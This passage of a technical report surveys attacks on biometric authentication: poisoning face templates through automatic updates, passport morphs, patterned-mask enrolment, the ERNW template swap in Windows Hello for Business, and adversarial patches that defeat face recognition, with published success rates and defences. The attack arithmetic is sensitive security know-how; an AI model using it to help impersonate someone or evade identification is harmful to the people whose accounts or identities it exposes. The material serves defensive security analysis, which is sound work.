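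Keeping only the latest sample is the worst of the update rules that forget old samples, because a single accepted sample can move the template by up to 0.96, more than twice as far as the attacker needs. This further supports NIST's warning against replacing a reference photograph with the latest successful one.

Some systems store samples separately and compare a new face with the nearest one. Because these systems don't average the samples, the owner's existing samples don't slow the attacker down. One accepted sample that lies 0.96 from the owner in the attacker's direction is only 0.44 from the attacker, whether the owner enrolled ten samples or a hundred.

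These numbers are minimums for an attacker who knows the template and can place every sample exactly at the edge of the accepted region. A real attacker has less control and will usually need more samples.

### When the owner keeps using the system

The seven samples also assume that the owner supplies none in the meantime. Kloft and Laskov analysed an attacker who supplies only a share ν of the updates, for a template that keeps the number of samples at n. Each attack sample moves the mean by r/n towards the attacker. Each of the owner's samples pulls it back by d/n on average, where d is the distance it has already moved. The two effects balance when

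ν × r = (1 − ν) × d, or d = r × ν / (1 − ν)

On average, the mean never moves further than that, however long the attack lasts. To move it by 0.44, the attacker has to supply at least 31% of the updates (0.44/1.40). Someone who occasionally picks up a colleague's phone is unlikely to supply that large a share, but someone who has it for an evening supplies all the updates during that time.

An attack carried out in one evening would not last unless the attacker submitted more than the minimum number of samples. If the system keeps every sample and the attacker stops after seven, the template no longer matches the attacker after two ordinary updates from the owner. A system that compares faces with the nearest stored sample doesn't recover this way, because the owner's later samples don't dilute the bad one.

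Once the system accepts the attacker's face, the attacker's ordinary logins also update the template. If a share p of the samples in the mean comes from the attacker's own face and the rest from the owner's, the mean lies 1.40 × p from the owner and 1.40 × (1 − p) from the attacker. Both can log in as long as p is between 31% and 69%. Below that range the attacker loses access, and above it the system rejects the owner, who would probably enrol again and so remove the attacker's samples.

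Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on network traffic, not biometrics. When the system started with 250 samples, attackers who supplied all the updates needed to add at most 35% as many samples to succeed. The attack progressed steadily even though the system discarded the stored sample nearest to each new one, which might seem safer because it keeps the stored set varied. In simulations with many dimensions (face embeddings usually have hundreds), the attack moved faster under this rule than when the system discarded an average sample.

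### Experiments on face templates

In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) applied the idea to faces. They photographed 40 people 60 times each with a webcam, in two sessions about two weeks apart, and averaged ten photographs of each person to make a template. The matcher was an early type without a neural network. Each person attacked everyone else, giving 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim.

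The first test used a template that discarded old samples, with a match threshold that initially let in about 1% of strangers. After five poisoned samples, the system accepted the attacker's face 10% to 20% of the time, and after ten, about half the time for most victims. Victims could log in as usual after five samples but much less often after ten, when their faces no longer resembled the template. A template that kept every sample slowed the attack, but the attacker's chances still rose noticeably within a few updates. Cutting the enrolled photographs from ten to five halved the number of poisoned samples needed, as the formula predicts.

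The experiment also shows that a strict update threshold can block most useful updates without stopping an attack. Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so high that no stranger's photograph had reached it in their validation data. In ordinary use, most people's templates never changed, because their own photographs didn't reach it either. The poisoned samples did, because an attacker can design them to be accepted.

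*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems with several templates per person, to other matchers and to attackers with less knowledge. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) gives an example in which the attacker has no access to the template, only a similar picture of the victim. The attack needed more samples but still worked. The system also quickly began to accept the victim less often, an effect the researchers say it can reduce by storing several templates.

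These early experiments gave the attacker an unrealistic amount of control. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that an attacker who can show the camera any picture and get it past the liveness check could simply show a picture of the victim each time. In their own experiment, the attacker could only present samples physically, had a single picture of the victim, and knew the feature extractor but not the stored template.

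The researchers used 500 people from the test part of VGGFace2. They set the thresholds with photographs of 100 of them and drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from the rest. Each template began with ten photographs, and the system added every sample it accepted. They tested three networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, with three classifiers, the rules that decide whether a sample matches a template. The centroid rule compares a new sample with the mean of the stored samples, the nearest-sample rule compares it with the closest stored sample, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the stored samples.

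An attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary photographs.

| Network | Classifier | After 1 sample | After 3 samples | After 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | Centroid | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| FaceNet | Nearest sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| FaceNet | One-class SVM | 6% | 35% | 81% |
| VGG16 | Centroid | 4% | 19% | 85% |
| VGG16 | Nearest sample | 61% | 98% | 100% |
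| VGG16 | One-class SVM | 9% | 42% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | Centroid | 2% | 20% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest sample | 38% | 95% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | One-class SVM | 9% | 54% | 87% |

The results fit the calculation well, which gave a minimum of seven samples for a typical attacker and victim. With FaceNet and the centroid rule, few attacks succeeded after three samples and most succeeded after ten. The early successes were presumably against victims whose faces were unusually close to the attacker's. The nearest-sample rule was by far the weakest, as expected, because it does not dilute the attacker's samples with older ones. Giving recent samples more weight has a similar effect to forgetting old ones. It raised the attack success rate after three samples from 9% to 55% for FaceNet with the centroid rule.

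During the attack, the system accepted the victim and rejected people other than the attacker almost as reliably as before, apart from a small rise in false matches with the SVM. The victim therefore had no reason to complain or enrol again. Kloft and Laskov had suggested watching for a rise in false rejections and restoring an earlier template when one appears. That check would rarely detect this attack, and it also needs a separate set of the user's samples, which a phone usually doesn't have.

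An attacker who didn't know the network did much worse. When the researchers prepared samples with one network and used them against another, about 15% of attacks succeeded after ten samples, with a range of 5% to 30% across pairs of networks. Most failures happened because the system never accepted a poisoned sample. Even these rates are optimistic for the attacker, who could still tune part of the method to the target system.

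The rates for a known network probably also overstate the danger to a well-configured product. The researchers set each threshold at the equal error rate, between 0.9% and 3.0%, so about one stranger in 30 to 110 would have matched without any attack. Apple puts the chance that a random person can unlock a phone with Face ID at less than one in a million. A stricter threshold means a smaller r, which quickly raises the number of samples needed, as the table of update rules shows. The experiment also used stored photographs instead of a live camera and had no liveness check.

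Lovisotto and colleagues modelled their update rule on the automatic updating in Apple's products. But Apple now says that Face ID keeps data added after a successful match only temporarily, so the data can't accumulate for ever as it did in the experiment. Apple doesn't publish how many matches the data lasts for, how close a match has to be, or how the phone combines the new data with the old.

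### Watching the direction of updates

Genuine updates scatter around the template because a person's photographs vary in many ways, but poisoned samples all have to shift the template towards the attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector on this difference. For two consecutive updates, it calculates the cosine similarity between the vectors from the template's mean to each sample. A value above a chosen limit means that both samples shift the template in a similar direction, so the system treats the updates as poisoned and removes them from the template.

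They compared the poisoned samples with more than 1.1 million honest updates, grouped by the kind of change. Each figure below is the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is as likely to flag an honest update as to miss a poisoned one.

| Honest change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
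| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All changes together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

The researchers summarise the range as 7% to 14%. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second sample, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photographs. An error rate of 7.7% for a single comparison would imply catching only about 92% of attacks, so the first steps of an attack may be easier to recognise than later ones.

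The false alarms come from the changes in appearance that updating is supposed to track. When someone starts wearing glasses, their new samples all differ from the old template in the same way. Sunglasses had the strongest effect, probably because they were rarer in the training data and the network had not learned to ignore them. At the threshold for FaceNet, the detector would flag about one in seven legitimate updates for people with glasses, and one in thirteen overall.

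A flag is therefore poor evidence that anyone has attacked the system. If one update in 1,000 were poisoned, the detector would raise about 77 false alarms for every attack sample it caught. But the system doesn't have to treat a flagged user as an attacker. It can discard the new sample or ask for a PIN, which takes an honest user a few seconds.

The detector needs two samples to compare, which is too late to stop an attacker who needs only one login. Under the nearest-sample rule, 38% to 61% of attacks had already succeeded after one sample. Lovisotto and colleagues report similar detection results with other classifiers. Because the detector compares neighbouring updates, it might also miss poisoned samples with the owner's own logins in between. The reported tests used unbroken series of poisoned samples, and an attacker who knew about the detector might behave differently.

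Biggio's group had earlier proposed limiting how far a template can move instead of the direction it moves in. If a series of updates quickly moves the mean outside a set region around the current template, the system discards them and restores the old mean. Lovisotto and colleagues object that genuine changes in appearance can look like an attack. In one of their examples, photographs of a man with a moustache formed a cluster away from his other photographs, so the limit could reject every photograph in that cluster. Both defences have trouble distinguishing a user whose appearance has changed from a different person.

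### Other safeguards

Asking for a PIN before every update addresses the problem more directly, because the evidence of identity no longer comes from the template. An attacker without the PIN can't change the template. But the PIN doesn't protect against someone who knows it. Suppose a phone updates the owner's template whenever a face almost matches and the person then enters the right passcode. A brother who looks like the owner and knows the passcode could get his face added just by borrowing the phone, and neither brother may realise why it now opens for him. Apple says that false matches are more likely for twins and siblings who look alike, and recommends a passcode to anyone concerned about this.

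Systems can also re-enrol people at intervals instead of updating their templates automatically. Parkinson and colleagues recommend scheduled re-enrolment to manage ageing in keystroke systems, because all four of their matching methods got worse at similar rates, so changing the method wouldn't solve the problem. Re-enrolment also removes any poisoned samples, provided that the system deletes the old template instead of adding to it. It is inconvenient for users, though, and an office with millions of records could not call everyone back every few weeks. Face recognition would not need such frequent re-enrolment, because faces change much more slowly than typing.

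Temporary updates are a compromise in which the system adapts to a beard or a week of sunburn, then returns to the enrolled data unless new samples support the change. A poisoned sample expires in the same way, but an attacker who returns often enough could renew it, so the system also needs to limit how much of the template can come from recent use. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, keeping that share well below 31% would stop the attacker in the example. Lookalikes start closer to the template, so stopping them requires a lower limit.

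A fixed original template gives the system something that an attacker can't move by supplying samples. Dibya and colleagues use a version of this in their keystroke system and call it a trust anchor. They want to prevent what they call frog-boiling, in which an impostor changes the system's idea of a user so slowly that no single step looks suspicious. The main network stays fixed, and only a small added part with 512 adjustable numbers adapts to changes in typing. During adaptation, the software scores each candidate version by

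score = separation − λ × distance from the anchor

where separation is how much further impostors are than genuine users from the template, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the anchor. A penalty discourages movement without forbidding it, so a large enough gain in separation can outweigh it. Their login system had an equal error rate of 3.77%, but that figure measures ordinary impostors and not someone who tries to move the template gradually.

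### Fingerprints, voices and typing

Attackers can also use updates to lock someone out. *LOPA*, an attack on fingerprint systems that update their own templates, cut the average rate of accepting the correct finger by 42.86%. Locking someone out could in principle be easier than impersonation, because the attacker only has to move the template away from the owner, not towards any particular person. But the owner will notice and can enrol again.

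The drift bound suggests that behavioural systems are more exposed than face recognition. Their error rates are high because many strangers lie close to the accepted region, so D is only a little larger than r and the template needs to move only a short way to accept one. They also most need to update often and forget old samples. In the free-text part of Dibya and colleagues' system, which checks people continuously as they type, a threshold that let in 5% of strangers still rejected 16% of genuine samples.

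Recent attacks on voice and behavioural systems have mostly targeted the training data rather than template updates. Jamdar and Belman (2025), in *SyntheticPop*, attacked a voice system that also checks for the small pops a speaker's breath makes in a microphone. They poisoned 20% of the training set and reported a success rate above 95%. The attack cut the system's accuracy from an already low 69% to 14%, so its operator would almost certainly have noticed. Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, planted triggers in models that recognise people by how they type, tap and scroll on a phone. The triggers succeeded 25% to 48% of the time, but the clean models already accepted 16% to 33% of ordinary impostors.

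Neither result measures how fast a voice or typing template would drift under automatic updates. Lovisotto and colleagues note that speaker recognition products update themselves much as face recognition does, so the same arithmetic should apply to products that average samples. To use it, an operator would need to know how many samples the template holds, how far a new sample can be from the template and still update it, and how far the nearest likely impostor is from the template.

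## False enrolment and replacement of stored templates

Automatic updates can corrupt a template gradually, but an attacker can also give a system the wrong template in one step, by enrolling a false one or overwriting a true one. Both attacks leave a false record in the system, whereas copying a template leaves the original record correct. News reports tend to describe both attacks as theft of biometric data.

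### Copying a template and changing one

If someone copies the template that the licensing office holds for the woman who applied at its kiosk, the office's record stays the same and the system still recognises her. But the thief may be able to use the copy to reconstruct a face close enough to match, or to look for her in other databases.

If an intruder replaces her template with one made from the intruder's own face, the office will treat the intruder as the woman, even though the camera, extractor and matcher all work correctly. The intruder needs no secret to make this template, only their own face. The record has lost its integrity, meaning that the stored numbers no longer belong to the person named beside them. False enrolment creates the same mismatch when the office first makes the record.

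| Act | What the attacker needs | What breaks | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a template | A way to read the database | Secrecy | Nothing recalls the copy, but some systems can issue a different template |
| Enrolling a false template | A sample that the office accepts | The link to the person, from the start | Enrolling again with better proof of identity |
| Replacing a true template | A way to write to the database | The link to the person, from then on | Enrolling again and closing the attacker's access |

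A face is harder to keep secret than a password, because anyone can photograph it in the street. A face recognition system therefore can't depend on nobody knowing what its users look like. It can still work if its stored templates are public, provided that its liveness check works, but not if strangers can change the templates.

### One passport photograph for two people

A morph is a blend of two people's photographs, and it can lead to a false enrolment even when the passport office is honest. A man whom border police are looking for finds an accomplice who resembles him, and the accomplice applies for a passport with a morph of their two faces. The clerk sees a likeness to the applicant, the office issues the passport, and both men can travel on it. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for agencies that want to detect morphs,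 call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. Countries digitally sign the data on a passport's chip, so a border gate can detect a photograph that someone swapped later. A morph passes this check because it was already in the data that the country signed.

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni gave the first academic description of the face-morphing attack in their 2014 paper *The Magic Passport*. People with little skill can now make morphs with phone apps. In 2018, activists in Germany got a photomontage into a passport. Nobody knows how common morphs are. According to Ngan and Grother, officials detected the known cases during ordinary border and immigration work.

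Simple geometry explains why both people match. Assume that the extractor places the blended face midway between the embeddings of the two people, and that those embeddings have a cosine similarity of c. If two ordinary photographs of one person score g, a live photograph of either person then scores about

g × √((1 + c) / 2)

against the morph. For two people whose embeddings are at right angles, c is 0 and the live photograph keeps 71% of its usual score. For two lookalikes with a c of 0.2, it keeps 77%. Real blends don't land exactly midway, but the formula gives the right idea of the size of the effect.

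It also suggests why better face recognition has not solved the problem. If the match threshold is 0.3 and two people have a c of 0, a weak extractor that gives genuine pairs 0.4 will score each live photograph at 0.28 against the morph, and the gate will reject both travellers. A good extractor that gives genuine pairs 0.7 will score each at 0.49, and the gate will accept both. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would stop this morph, but also turn away honest travellers whose old passport photographs score below 0.5.

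NIST's measurements fit this. Its ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, reports the share of morphs that match both people when the threshold is set so that one in 10,000 comparisons between strangers gives a false match. Mei Ngan told a workshop in 2026 that the most accurate algorithms are still highly susceptible to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years, five leading developers, including Cognitec and Idemia, greatly reduced their algorithms' missed matches but made them little or no less vulnerable to morphs. NIST hopes that an algorithm able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs. This is plausible because both tasks depend on small details that a blended face can't copy from two people at once.

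### How often software catches a morph

Morph detectors come in two kinds. A single-image detector examines one suspect photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or unnatural edges around the iris and nostrils. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with one that officials know is genuine, such as a picture from a border gate.

| Detector | Morphs caught in the best cases |
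|---|---|
| Single-image, trained on the software that made the morph | Up to 100% |
| Single-image, unfamiliar software | Well below 40% |
| Differential | 72% to 90% |

NIST gave these figures in August 2025, and the first row is for a false detection rate of 1%. Single-image detectors learn the traces that particular morphing programs leave, so a new program can defeat them, and retouching can remove the traces. Differential detectors are more consistent because they mostly build on face recognition and use identity as evidence. In 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that would catch about 72% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1%.

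A morph detector is less useful when morphs are rare. At a false detection rate of 1%, a passport office with 10,000 applications a day would flag about 100 honest applicants. If ten of the applications contained morphs and the detector caught 40% of them, four of the 104 flagged photographs would be morphs. If only one application in 10,000 contained a morph, the office would catch one every two or three days and check about 250 honest photographs for each. A passport office could handle that workload. NIST's leaderboard uses a stricter false detection rate of 0.3%, which would flag about 30 honest applicants a day but miss more morphs.

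At a border gate, the same 1% false alarm rate delays people in a queue. If 50,000 travellers a day used an airport's gates, 500 honest ones would have to see an officer. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. Ngan and Grother describe an airport that keeps its total rejections down by making the face matcher slightly less strict. That would admit more ordinary impostors, so it makes sense only where morphs are the greater threat. They also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves.

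Two photographs of the same person normally get a high similarity score and photographs of strangers a low one, so an official has reason to suspect a flagged photograph from a recent passport if it scores in between. Age, injury, surgery and poor pictures also lower scores, so Ngan and Grother advise taking a new, high-quality photograph of the traveller and comparing again. If the score is still far below the usual range for one person, and the passport is much less than ten years old, a morph is more likely.

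When someone renews a passport, the office can search its own database for faces that match the new photograph. An honest applicant's earlier photographs should score very high, while a morph may match two people, both with lower scores. Some passports also hold fingerprints, which offices often collect in person, and the accomplice's fingerprints will not match those of the man who borrows the passport.

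### Enrolling in a patterned mask

An insider who enrols wearing a specially computed pattern can share the record with any number of accomplices who later wear the same pattern, whereas a morph is shared by two people. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) introduced this attack under the name FIBA. It exploits the extractor's reliance on a small subset of facial features to tell people apart. The pattern covers or outweighs those features with its own, so the extractor produces similar embeddings for everyone who wears it. Unlike model poisoning, the attack requires no access to the training data.

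Le Roux and colleagues re-ran the attack against a complete pipeline. They computed the pattern with different extractors from the ones they attacked, so the attackers didn't need a copy of the target extractor. The detector found 97.6% of faces carrying the pattern, the liveness check passed 24.9% of those, and 97.1% of the resulting pairs of strangers matched. Multiplying these rates gives the overall survival rate of 23.6%.

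When Le Roux and colleagues also poisoned the extractors by training them to respond to a mask of this kind, 97.5% to 97.9% of pairs matched, less than one percentage point more than with a clean extractor.

Liveness detection was the main obstacle, and both the insider and the accomplice have to pass it. About 24% of faces with the pattern got through both the detector and the liveness check, so the attack would succeed only about 6% of the time if the insider and accomplice had one attempt each. The success rate could well be lower for a printed mask on a moving face, because the test used photographs with the pattern added by software. To limit repeated attempts, a system should count failed enrolments and send repeated failures to staff.

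Asking for a second enrolment photograph without any face covering would probably expose the insider. The attack requires the pattern to dominate the embedding, so the insider's bare face should not match the template made from the first photograph.

### Taking the photograph under supervision

Both attacks depend on the office accepting a picture that it did not properly control. Ngan and Grother count prevention among the most effective defences, with a trained attendant taking the photograph in person and sending it directly to the issuing agency. Certified photographers could do this at town halls or post offices to save applicants a long journey. The applicant never holds the image file and so cannot blend it with another person's.

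They trust unattended equipment less. A photo booth or a secure phone application can send its pictures straight to the agency, but someone might show the camera a morph on a tablet. Such equipment therefore needs liveness detection and protection against tampering. If a remote service's morph detector flags an applicant, the service can also send that person to a staffed office, provided one is within reach.

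Supervision takes years to take full effect. Many passports are valid for ten years, so a country that started taking every photograph live in December 2026 could still have morphs in circulation in 2036. Its border gates would also still process passports from countries that accept applicants' own pictures.

The attendant also has to ask the person to remove any mask or patterned accessory. Even then, a live photograph proves only that the picture shows the person at the counter, not what that person's name is. Someone with a stolen birth certificate could still enrol under the name on it.

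### Another face in Windows Hello for Business

An attacker who controls the computer that stores a template can replace it without any deception at enrolment. Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald, researchers at the German security company ERNW, demonstrated this against Windows Hello for Business at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Windows Hello for Business is Microsoft's system for signing in to a company network without a password. Their work was part of Windows Dissected, a project that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) funds.

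When an employee sets the system up, the computer creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the company's identity service. At each login, the computer compares the employee's face with the stored template. If they match, Windows uses the private key to sign a message that proves the employee's identity to the network. The network receives the signature but no evidence about the face.

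ERNW first found that on a computer with two enrolled users, a local administrator (someone with full control of that one machine) could swap the identities attached to their templates. The administrator's face then opened the other user's network account. Later, at Black Hat, the researchers inserted a template they had made on a different computer. According to the technology news site TechSpot, one of them enrolled on a separate laptop, and the other's machine then accepted that face and granted access to the network account.

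Windows encrypts the templates and stores a hash of the database to reveal changes. But *Windows Hello for Business*, a post on ERNW's own blog, Insinuator, explains that everything needed to derive the encryption key is on the computer. The biometric service has to open the database without anyone entering a password, so an administrator can do the same. The key protects both the templates and the hash, so anyone who can use it can read the records and write new ones that Windows accepts as valid.

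The system therefore failed to keep control of one computer separate from a user's identity on the whole network. A support technician may need administrator rights on an employee's laptop, but those rights should not let the technician sign in to the company's servers as that employee.

The BSI argues that a PIN would protect that boundary better. Fame Systems' *Windows Hello Under the Microscope* (2026), a company blog's summary of the BSI's findings, says that with a PIN the user supplies new information at each login, whereas biometrics only unlock keys already on the machine. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, also blocks repeated guesses. If it allowed ten guesses at a random six-digit PIN, an administrator would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding it, but with face recognition and no further protection the administrator would not need to guess.

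### Microsoft's position and Enhanced Sign-in Security

According to TechSpot, Microsoft says that the attacker must already have administrative access, and that an optional mode called Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) protects against the attack. The first point has some merit, because no login method is fully safe on a machine where an administrator can install software that records everything the employee types, including a PIN. But the administrator would have to wait for the employee to type the PIN, whereas changing a template lets them sign in while the employee is on holiday. Microsoft also advertises the system as a way to protect network accounts, and companies routinely give some staff control over other people's computers.

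With Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), Windows matches faces in an area of memory that a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, isolates from everything else. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* explains that the camera writes its picture directly into this area. The matching software creates the templates there and encrypts them with keys that only the isolated area can use, so an administrator of ordinary Windows can't read the templates or create valid ones. ERNW's researchers agree that ESS mitigates the problem.

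According to Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs Enhanced Sign-in Security*, ESS fingerprint readers store templates and match fingerprints internally, then send Windows only the result over an encrypted channel. A Microsoft certificate proves that the reader is trusted hardware, which should stop an attacker from substituting a device that approves everyone.

Many computers can't use this mode because it needs a particular combination of camera, firmware and processor. TechSpot reports that many company machines don't have it switched on by default. Osswald said that machines without Intel chips may lack the secure camera sensor, according to Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business*. External cameras still don't work with ESS.

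Press reports also mentioned moving the templates into the TPM. According to ERNW's account, this alone would achieve little because Windows would still have to fetch the templates, or the key to them, without a secret from the user, and an administrator could make the same request. ESS works because it moves the comparison itself out of the administrator's reach.

### What has changed since 2025

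The weakness on machines without ESS appears to remain. ERNW's researchers expected Microsoft not to change the design, because ESS already exists and Microsoft had left similar problems unresolved. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026) announced that the BSI had published the full analysis, about 170 pages long, in July 2026. Fame Systems reports that the BSI still found very few sensors that fully support ESS.

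The BSI recommends switching ESS on where possible and enrolling only one user per device. A shared computer holds several people's templates, and any user with administrator rights could take over the others' accounts. Limiting enrolment to one user doesn't protect an employee whose own laptop is controlled by someone else. The BSI also judged a sufficiently long PIN to be safer in some respects than biometrics without ESS, but only against a local administrator. It still considers the system effective against phishing and stolen passwords.

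On 11 August 2026, Microsoft patched another weakness, described in its *CVE-2026-61928 Windows Hello Tampering Vulnerability*. The weakness let someone with an ordinary account change protected system data, and Microsoft rated it 5.5 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft credits a different researcher and does not mention administrators. The patch probably doesn't affect the ERNW attack, which starts with rights that an ordinary account lacks.

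### What template protection achieves

Encryption is one of several template protection methods. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 describes three properties that a protected template should have. Irreversibility means that nobody can reconstruct a person's face or fingerprint from the stored record. Unlinkability means that nobody can tell whether records in two databases belong to the same person. Renewability means that the operator can cancel a record and issue a different one from the same face.

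Plain embeddings lack at least the last two of these properties. Two offices that use the same extractor will store nearly the same numbers for the same person, so anyone with both databases can link that person's records. Taking a new photograph after a leak would produce nearly the same embedding.

A cancelable template solves this by changing the embedding with a secret transformation before storage. The simplest is a rotation R, which turns every embedding by the same amount and so leaves the angles between them unchanged:

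cos(Ra, Rb) = cos(a, b)

Suppose the woman's embedding is (3, 4) and the first office applies a quarter turn, so it stores (−4, 3). Her next photograph gives (4, 3), which the office turns into (−3, 4). This scores 0.96 against the stored record, the same as without the rotation. A second office that applies no rotation stores (3, 4), which scores 0 against the first office's record, so a direct comparison doesn't link them. If the first database leaks, the office can switch to a half turn and store (−3, −4), which also scores 0 against the stolen record.

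Anyone who learns the rotation applied to a stored embedding can reverse it. For embeddings of 512 numbers, an attacker could calculate the rotation from 512 independent pairs of original and rotated embeddings. Transformations that discard information, for example by keeping only the sign of each rotated number, are harder to reverse but lose some accuracy. An attacker also doesn't need to recover the exact original, because any face that scores above the threshold will match.

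Encrypted matching uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so even the computer that compares the embeddings cannot read them. The server multiplies and adds the encrypted embeddings, and a separate party with the decryption key learns only the score. This takes far more computation than an ordinary comparison, which matters most in searches of millions of records.

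### Who holds the key and who may write

Even if a supplier encrypts its templates, anyone who can use the key may be able to copy them, and anyone who can create a record that the system accepts may be able to replace them.

| Storage | Who can decrypt a template | Who can insert a valid one |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Hello for Business without ESS | Windows and any local administrator | Windows and any local administrator |
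| Face recognition with ESS | The isolated area | The isolated area |
| Homomorphic encryption with a public key | The holder of the private key | Anyone who can write to the database |
| Encrypted and signed by a separate enrolment system | The matching system | The enrolment system |

The third row is the clearest case against relying on encryption. In public-key encryption, one key encrypts and another decrypts, and the encrypting key need not be secret. An intruder could encrypt a template of their own face with the public key and store it under the woman's name. Keeping the templates secret would not reveal the change. An intruder might not even need a key, since the matcher can still read two encrypted records after they are swapped between names. ERNW's first finding was of this kind, because it left the templates unchanged and only reassigned them to different people.

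ISO/IEC 24745 therefore treats integrity as a separate requirement from confidentiality. An office can meet the integrity requirement with a digital signature that covers both the template and the person's name, as passports do. If the signing key is on the enrolment system and not on the database server, a database administrator can delete or damage the woman's record but can't put another face under her name. The signature should also cover a version number, with the current number stored elsewhere. Otherwise an intruder could restore an old record that the office had cancelled.

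Automatic updating makes it harder to protect templates with signatures. If the matching software changes templates after each login, it must be able to sign them, so an attacker who takes over the matching machine can sign them too. An office that wants to keep signing separate from matching has to give up automatic updates or send each one to the enrolment system for approval.

A more ambitious approach, the biometric cryptosystem, stores data from which only a sufficiently similar face can recover a secret, and that secret unlocks the account. If an administrator replaced the stored data with data from their own face, that face would recover a different secret, and the account would stay locked. ERNW's researchers call this the only real solution to the missing secret in Windows Hello, but say it would require a massive overhaul.

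A face would still be weak protection on its own. At a false match rate of one in a million, an attacker with the stored data would need to try about a million faces, which a computer could do quickly. That is no more secure than a six-digit PIN with no limit on guesses. An attacker with a good photograph of the victim might need only one try. The system would therefore have to combine the face with a secret in protected hardware.

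Offices that keep the original enrolment photographs can do a simpler check by computing each person's embedding again on a separate machine and comparing it with the stored template. A large difference means that the template has changed or that the office has changed its extractor. An intruder who also replaced the photograph would pass this check, but a search of the whole database might then find the same face under two names. The check can't detect a morph, because the photograph and the template agree.

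## Attacks on the comparison and the final decision

An attacker can make a system give a wrong answer even when all its templates are genuine. The attacker can supply a sample that the extractor network misreads. With access to the machine or its software, an attacker can instead change the comparison score, the match threshold, the yes-or-no output or the weights in the running copy of the extractor.

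### Patterns that change a score

Someone who wants to impersonate another person can compute a pattern to wear or to add to a picture. The software looks for

p* = argmax cos(F(A(x, p)), t)

where x is a picture of the attacker, A(x, p) is the same picture with the pattern p added, F is the extractor, and t is the template of the person the attacker wants to match. The term argmax means the pattern, among those the attacker could actually use, that gives the highest score. Someone who only wants to avoid recognition uses their own template as t and looks for the lowest score, which researchers call dodging. The search resembles training, except that the software adjusts the picture and leaves the network alone.

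Small changes to a picture can have a large effect on the score because a picture contains so many numbers. A picture of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, a common input size for extractors, contains 37,632. Random noise raises some of these numbers and lowers others, so most of the effects on the score cancel out. An attacker who knows which way each number moves the score can make the effects add up. If every number matters equally, the total effect is about √37,632, or 194, times the typical effect of random noise of the same strength.

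Cameras don't reliably capture such fine changes, so physical attacks use bold patterns on part of the face. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, 2016) reported that a pattern printed on eyeglass frames could let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as someone else. Other researchers have since used stickers, hats, cloth masks and make-up.

Raising the match threshold makes impersonation harder, because the attacker's pattern has to produce a higher score. It also makes dodging easier, because the attacker's score against their own record doesn't have to drop as far. A phone lock mainly needs protection against impersonation, and a police watchlist against dodging.

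### Tests on people's faces

Recent tests on volunteers have mostly measured dodging. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues filmed ten people walking towards a camera with a grey patterned patch on the forehead. They had computed the pattern with an ArcFace extractor, which misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, an older extractor not used to design the pattern, misidentified the wearer in 92% to 99% of frames. Covering the forehead alone does not explain these results, since a plain grey rectangle added to photographs defeated ArcFace only about 2% of the time.

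A watchlist camera usually captures a passer-by in more than one frame. If the system still identified the patch's wearer correctly in 30% of frames, and the frames were independent, there would be an 83% chance of at least one correct result in five frames. Neighbouring frames are alike, so the real figure would be lower, but the patch would hide its wearer less well than the per-frame rates suggest.

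Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial camera whose software they could not inspect. Volunteers held a phone near the mouth, and its screen showed a pattern computed with three openly available extractors. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 48% or 56% of trials, depending on the version of the pattern, compared with 24% to 28% for three older methods. A blank screen or random pattern did not prevent recognition. Each figure comes from 125 trials on only five people, and a guard would probably notice somebody holding a phone to their mouth.

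Face paint is the best-documented attack that works much better on computers than on people. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) computed patterns of stripes and chevrons and used an image generator to add them to 92 photographs of 32 people. They then painted three patterns, one of them random, on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs. The table shows how accurately each extractor matched pictures of the same person.

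| Extractor | Volunteers, no paint | Volunteers, random pattern | Volunteers, strongest pattern | Same pattern, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 31.0% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
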